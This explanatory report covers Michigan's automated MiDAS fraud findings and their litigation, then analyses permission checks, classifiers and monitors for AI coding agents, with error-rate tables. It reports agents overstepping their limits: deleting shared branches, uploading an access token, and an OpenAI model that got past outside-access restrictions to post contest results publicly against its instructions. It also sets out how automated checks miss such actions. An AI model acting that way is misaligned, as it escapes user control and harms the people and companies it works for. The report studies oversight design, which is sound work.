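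The last condition would have helped Grant Bauserman, who led the main suit for damages. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015 while his case was unresolved. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it eventually returned his money.

The agency argued that Bauserman had sued too late and that the state constitution gave him no right to damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from when the state took a person's property, which made Bauserman's claim timely but excluded anyone whose losses had begun before 9 March 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) the court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their due process right to proper notice and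 a hearing. Two dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed courts to award damages, but thought that this case did not meet it.

The two sides agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports more than 3,000 recipients. The agency had reviewed the cases of nearly 50,000 people, so the settlement paid only a small share of those the agency had accused.

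### The defence

The agency's main defence was that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid, and that it had been wrong only about their intent. This is a reasonable point about the overpayments, but the justification for the penalties was intent. Moffett-Massey also testified that automated findings were unprecedented and that staff had no reason to think them illegal.

The defendants could also point to the plaintiffs' own conduct. Claimants had agreed to keep their addresses current and to read the agency's messages, and some had done neither. One plaintiff conceded that she had mistakenly misreported her wages. She and another plaintiff later admitted fraud in bankruptcy agreements over their debts, but an admission made while trying to settle with a creditor is weak evidence of intent.

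FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, said it had only coded the rules the agency gave it. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised on and managed the project, said it had no power over policy. CSG had recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, which would have been level 4. However, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier. CSG had also recommended averaging wages and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". The district court thought both companies were connected closely enough to the harm for the case against them to continue.

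The two supervisors left in the case, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, won on appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) wrote for the court that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of "clearly established law". By then, the case covered only four people, and the state had offered them several protections before taking any benefits. The ruling shields the officials from damages but does not establish that the system worked well.

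### The opposite error

The agency later missed ineligible claims, paying more than $245 million on them between January 2020 and October 2022, according to an audit described in Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The end of automated fraud findings was probably not the main cause, since claims surged during the pandemic. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), the agency announced that it would replace its "antiquated" computer system. At a later legislative hearing reported by News From The States, an official said the "previous system", probably MiDAS, had struggled with pandemic claims.

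Some of the ineligible payments went to people in prison. Software can check for this against a list without judging anyone's intent, so a designer could let it hold such a payment and leave any accusation of fraud to an investigator. In its reply to the auditors (2023), the agency said that MiDAS could already stop payments on ordinary claims when it received conflicting information about an important fact. A wrongly held payment does less damage than a penalty of four times the benefits, and the claimant notices it within days. It can still leave her unable to pay the rent, so the agency would need to resolve these cases quickly.

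## Permission checks for AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents can get so many requests to approve the agents' actions that they stop reading them. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in Michigan, where a claimant could go a year without hearing of a decision against her.

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. It uses the results to choose its next step. Most steps are harmless, but the agent can also delete a database or send private code to strangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of its agent's mistakes. The agent deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project) after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to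 restructure a live database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour because the agent pursued the user's goal by means the user had not approved.

### Four settings

Users can choose how much a coding agent does without asking. The main settings correspond roughly to these levels on the ten-level scale:

| Setting | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | The user | 5 |
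| Ask only for some actions | The user for some kinds of action, nobody for the rest | 5 or 7 |
| Automated check | A second model | 7 |
| Never ask | Nobody | 7 |

The scale can't distinguish between the last two settings, because in both the agent acts without the user's consent and she sees the result afterwards. They differ only in whether a detector can block the action first. The same product can also have different levels in different settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates the autonomy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from L1 to L4 depending on the mode.

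OpenAI's agent, Codex, has two layers of control. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a *sandbox* enforced by the operating system limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current project, and network access is off by default. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI lists policies under which the agent asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks. The user can also hand these requests to an automated reviewer.

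Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which stores earlier versions of files. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and prompts the user. This is a simple form of referral, but it depends on the number of blocks, whereas the three-zone rule would base it on how much harm the action could do.

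Auto mode was optional at first. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, which moved many users who had not chosen another setting from level 5 to level 7.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, not because they think the plan is dangerous.

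Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which resembles the cry-wolf effect.

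Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic, which ran the study, has a commercial interest in the result. It also reports no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment. People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that handled email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about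 60% of those seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer. With so few requests, and so many of them overreaching, the participants had little chance to form a habit of approving.

A third group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. So asking only about serious kinds of action doesn't guarantee that people will judge those requests well.

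Many programmers avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the requests turned off, and that about half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules that let some commands through without a request. Without an automated check, these people would often have no check at all.

### The developers' own error rates

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had rejected or someone had later flagged, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

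| | False alarm rate | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, data sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the data are compatible with a rate from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that someone noticed, so it omits dangerous actions that both the employees and later review missed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the results may look better than they would on new cases.

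In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Recognising dangerous commands more reliably would not fix this, because the same command is acceptable if the user asked for it.

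OpenAI published comparable figures in April 2026 in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates its results with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. In separate tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many they tested.

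Denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. The lower figure looks better because it includes many easy cases, as with the conflict probe in air traffic control. An approval rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because some approvals may be wrong and some denials right.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the safety system may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode. If it flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

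### Independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, many deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old computing job when similar jobs belonged to other people. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe.

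Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%). Many of the misses were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check by its classifier. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets as close together as possible. One of their four kinds of task produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would have been 64%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The test still identifies a real weakness, because people do give vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on harmless but underspecified requests and found that they went beyond the intended limits across different models and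 products.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overeager actions | Not stated | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, mostly vague requests | 142 | 81% |

The share of dangerous actions that a check misses therefore depends heavily on which actions the tester collects. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constant permission requests, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

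### Errors in 10,000 actions

The number of errors also depends on the base rate of dangerous, unauthorised actions. The next table applies Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17% to 10,000 actions that reach the check.

| Dangerous actions | False stops | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
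| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

Nobody has published the true base rate, but two sources help estimate it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model judged 0.8% of nearly a million actions by other companies' agents to be irreversible. Most of these were probably intended, such as an email to a customer, so the share that was both irreversible and unwanted should be much lower. OpenAI's figures also suggest a low rate, of about 8 dangerous actions in 10,000 if all 7 denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous actions. The middle row is therefore a reasonable guess for ordinary work. At that rate, about one in twelve long sessions, each with 500 checked actions, would include a miss.

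At the same base rate, Ji and colleagues' error rates would produce nearly 2,000 false stops and 8 misses. Programmers don't make only borderline requests, but those who often give vague instructions should expect worse results than the table shows.

Even if only 17% of stops are right, the false ones go to the agent, not a person, and the agent usually tries something else. A false stop therefore does far less harm here than in a cockpit or a hospital, which makes a cautious threshold more practical. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the fast filter alone would make about 850 false stops and miss 0.7 dangerous actions. The second stage removes about 810 of those false stops but adds one miss. It is worth having only if a miss is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false stop, which is true of some actions but clearly not all.

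### What each error costs

Anthropic graded the harm in its flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Such differences affect the choice of automation level through the expected cost formula.

The costs in the following example are invented. A false stop wastes $1 of computing and delay. A careful person catches every dangerous action, but takes $2 worth of time to review each action. For each kind of action, 10 in 10,000 are dangerous, and the check has Anthropic's error rates. The last three columns give the expected cost of 10,000 actions.

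| Action | Cost of one miss | Never ask | Automated check | Careful review of every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit that version control can undo | $2 | $20 | $43 | $20,000 |
| Deleted database with a recent backup | $5,000 | $50,000 | $8,540 | $20,000 |
| Private code sent outside the company | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | $850,040 | $20,000 |

Each row has a different best level, even though the automated check and the base rate are the same in all of them. The agent should make local edits without asking, use the automated check before it touches the database, and get a person's approval before it sends code outside. With these numbers, the automated check is the cheapest choice when a miss costs between about $5 and $12,000. A designer couldn't choose any of the three levels knowing only that the check misses 17% of dangerous actions.

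The figures in the last column hold only if the reviewer stays careful. If she catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, reviewing the outgoing code has an expected cost of $4.3 million, five times that of the automated check. A person's approval is useful only if she gets few enough requests to read them. It therefore makes sense to stop asking about local edits, both to save time and so that she still pays attention when the agent asks to send something outside.

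Developers already vary the level of automation by action to some extent. In its own offices, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected internet destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic has added "hard denies" for sending code or secrets outside, which its classifier is meant never to approve. The user must leave auto mode or run the command herself (level 1). The classifier also appears to become stricter as the stakes rise. In Ji and colleagues' test, its false alarm rate rose from 9% for low-impact targets to 35% for high-impact ones, while its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%. For major changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

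How easily an action can be undone depends on the situation as well as the name of the action. Deleting a database does much less harm if there is a backup from an hour ago than if there is none. An edit to a project file is easy to undo unless another program has already acted on it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because the project's own files define what the command does.

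Wu and colleagues designed a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows an automated reviewer what changed, and keeps the result only if the reviewer approves. In their test on 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this system, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. However, they were evaluating their own system. They also ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the 14.8% doesn't describe the product Anthropic ships. The comparison still suggests that a check can work better when it has information about an action's effects.

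The method works only for effects that the computer can undo. Restoring a copy brings back a deleted file, but it can't recall a message or password that has left the machine, so Wu and colleagues disconnect the network during the trial run. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. This limits the damage when the check misses a harmful action, instead of relying on the check to miss fewer.

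### More autonomy with experience

Users tend to raise the level themselves as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

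Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In Anthropic's classification, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Few of the common reasons involved danger. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start.

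Interrupting an agent is a good way to supervise reversible work, because the user can undo the last few steps, but it is a poor safeguard against quick, irreversible actions such as sending a message. A user who no longer follows individual actions is also unlikely to notice if the automated check becomes less reliable. People are slow to detect such a decline even when they can verify every output.

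### A level lowered and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company withdrew autonomy from an agent after giving it too much. A small number of staff had been using a new model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve its entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submitted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model got past restrictions on outside access and posted there.

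OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was small because the submission contained a useful technique for a public contest. If it had contained customers' data, the harm to the company would have been much larger, even if OpenAI had closed it just as quickly.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session, because actions that are each acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. If the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored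 limited access, allowing the agent to work alone for long periods again but sending some doubtful cases to a person.

OpenAI based this decision partly on a replay of a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. This is a sensible first test but not a strong one, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures of the same kind. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. If OpenAI rated it minor because nothing happened, the rating understates the risk, which depends on what the command could have done.

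OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI says the adjustment did not weaken the safeguards, but its account gives no false alarm or miss rates from before or after the change.
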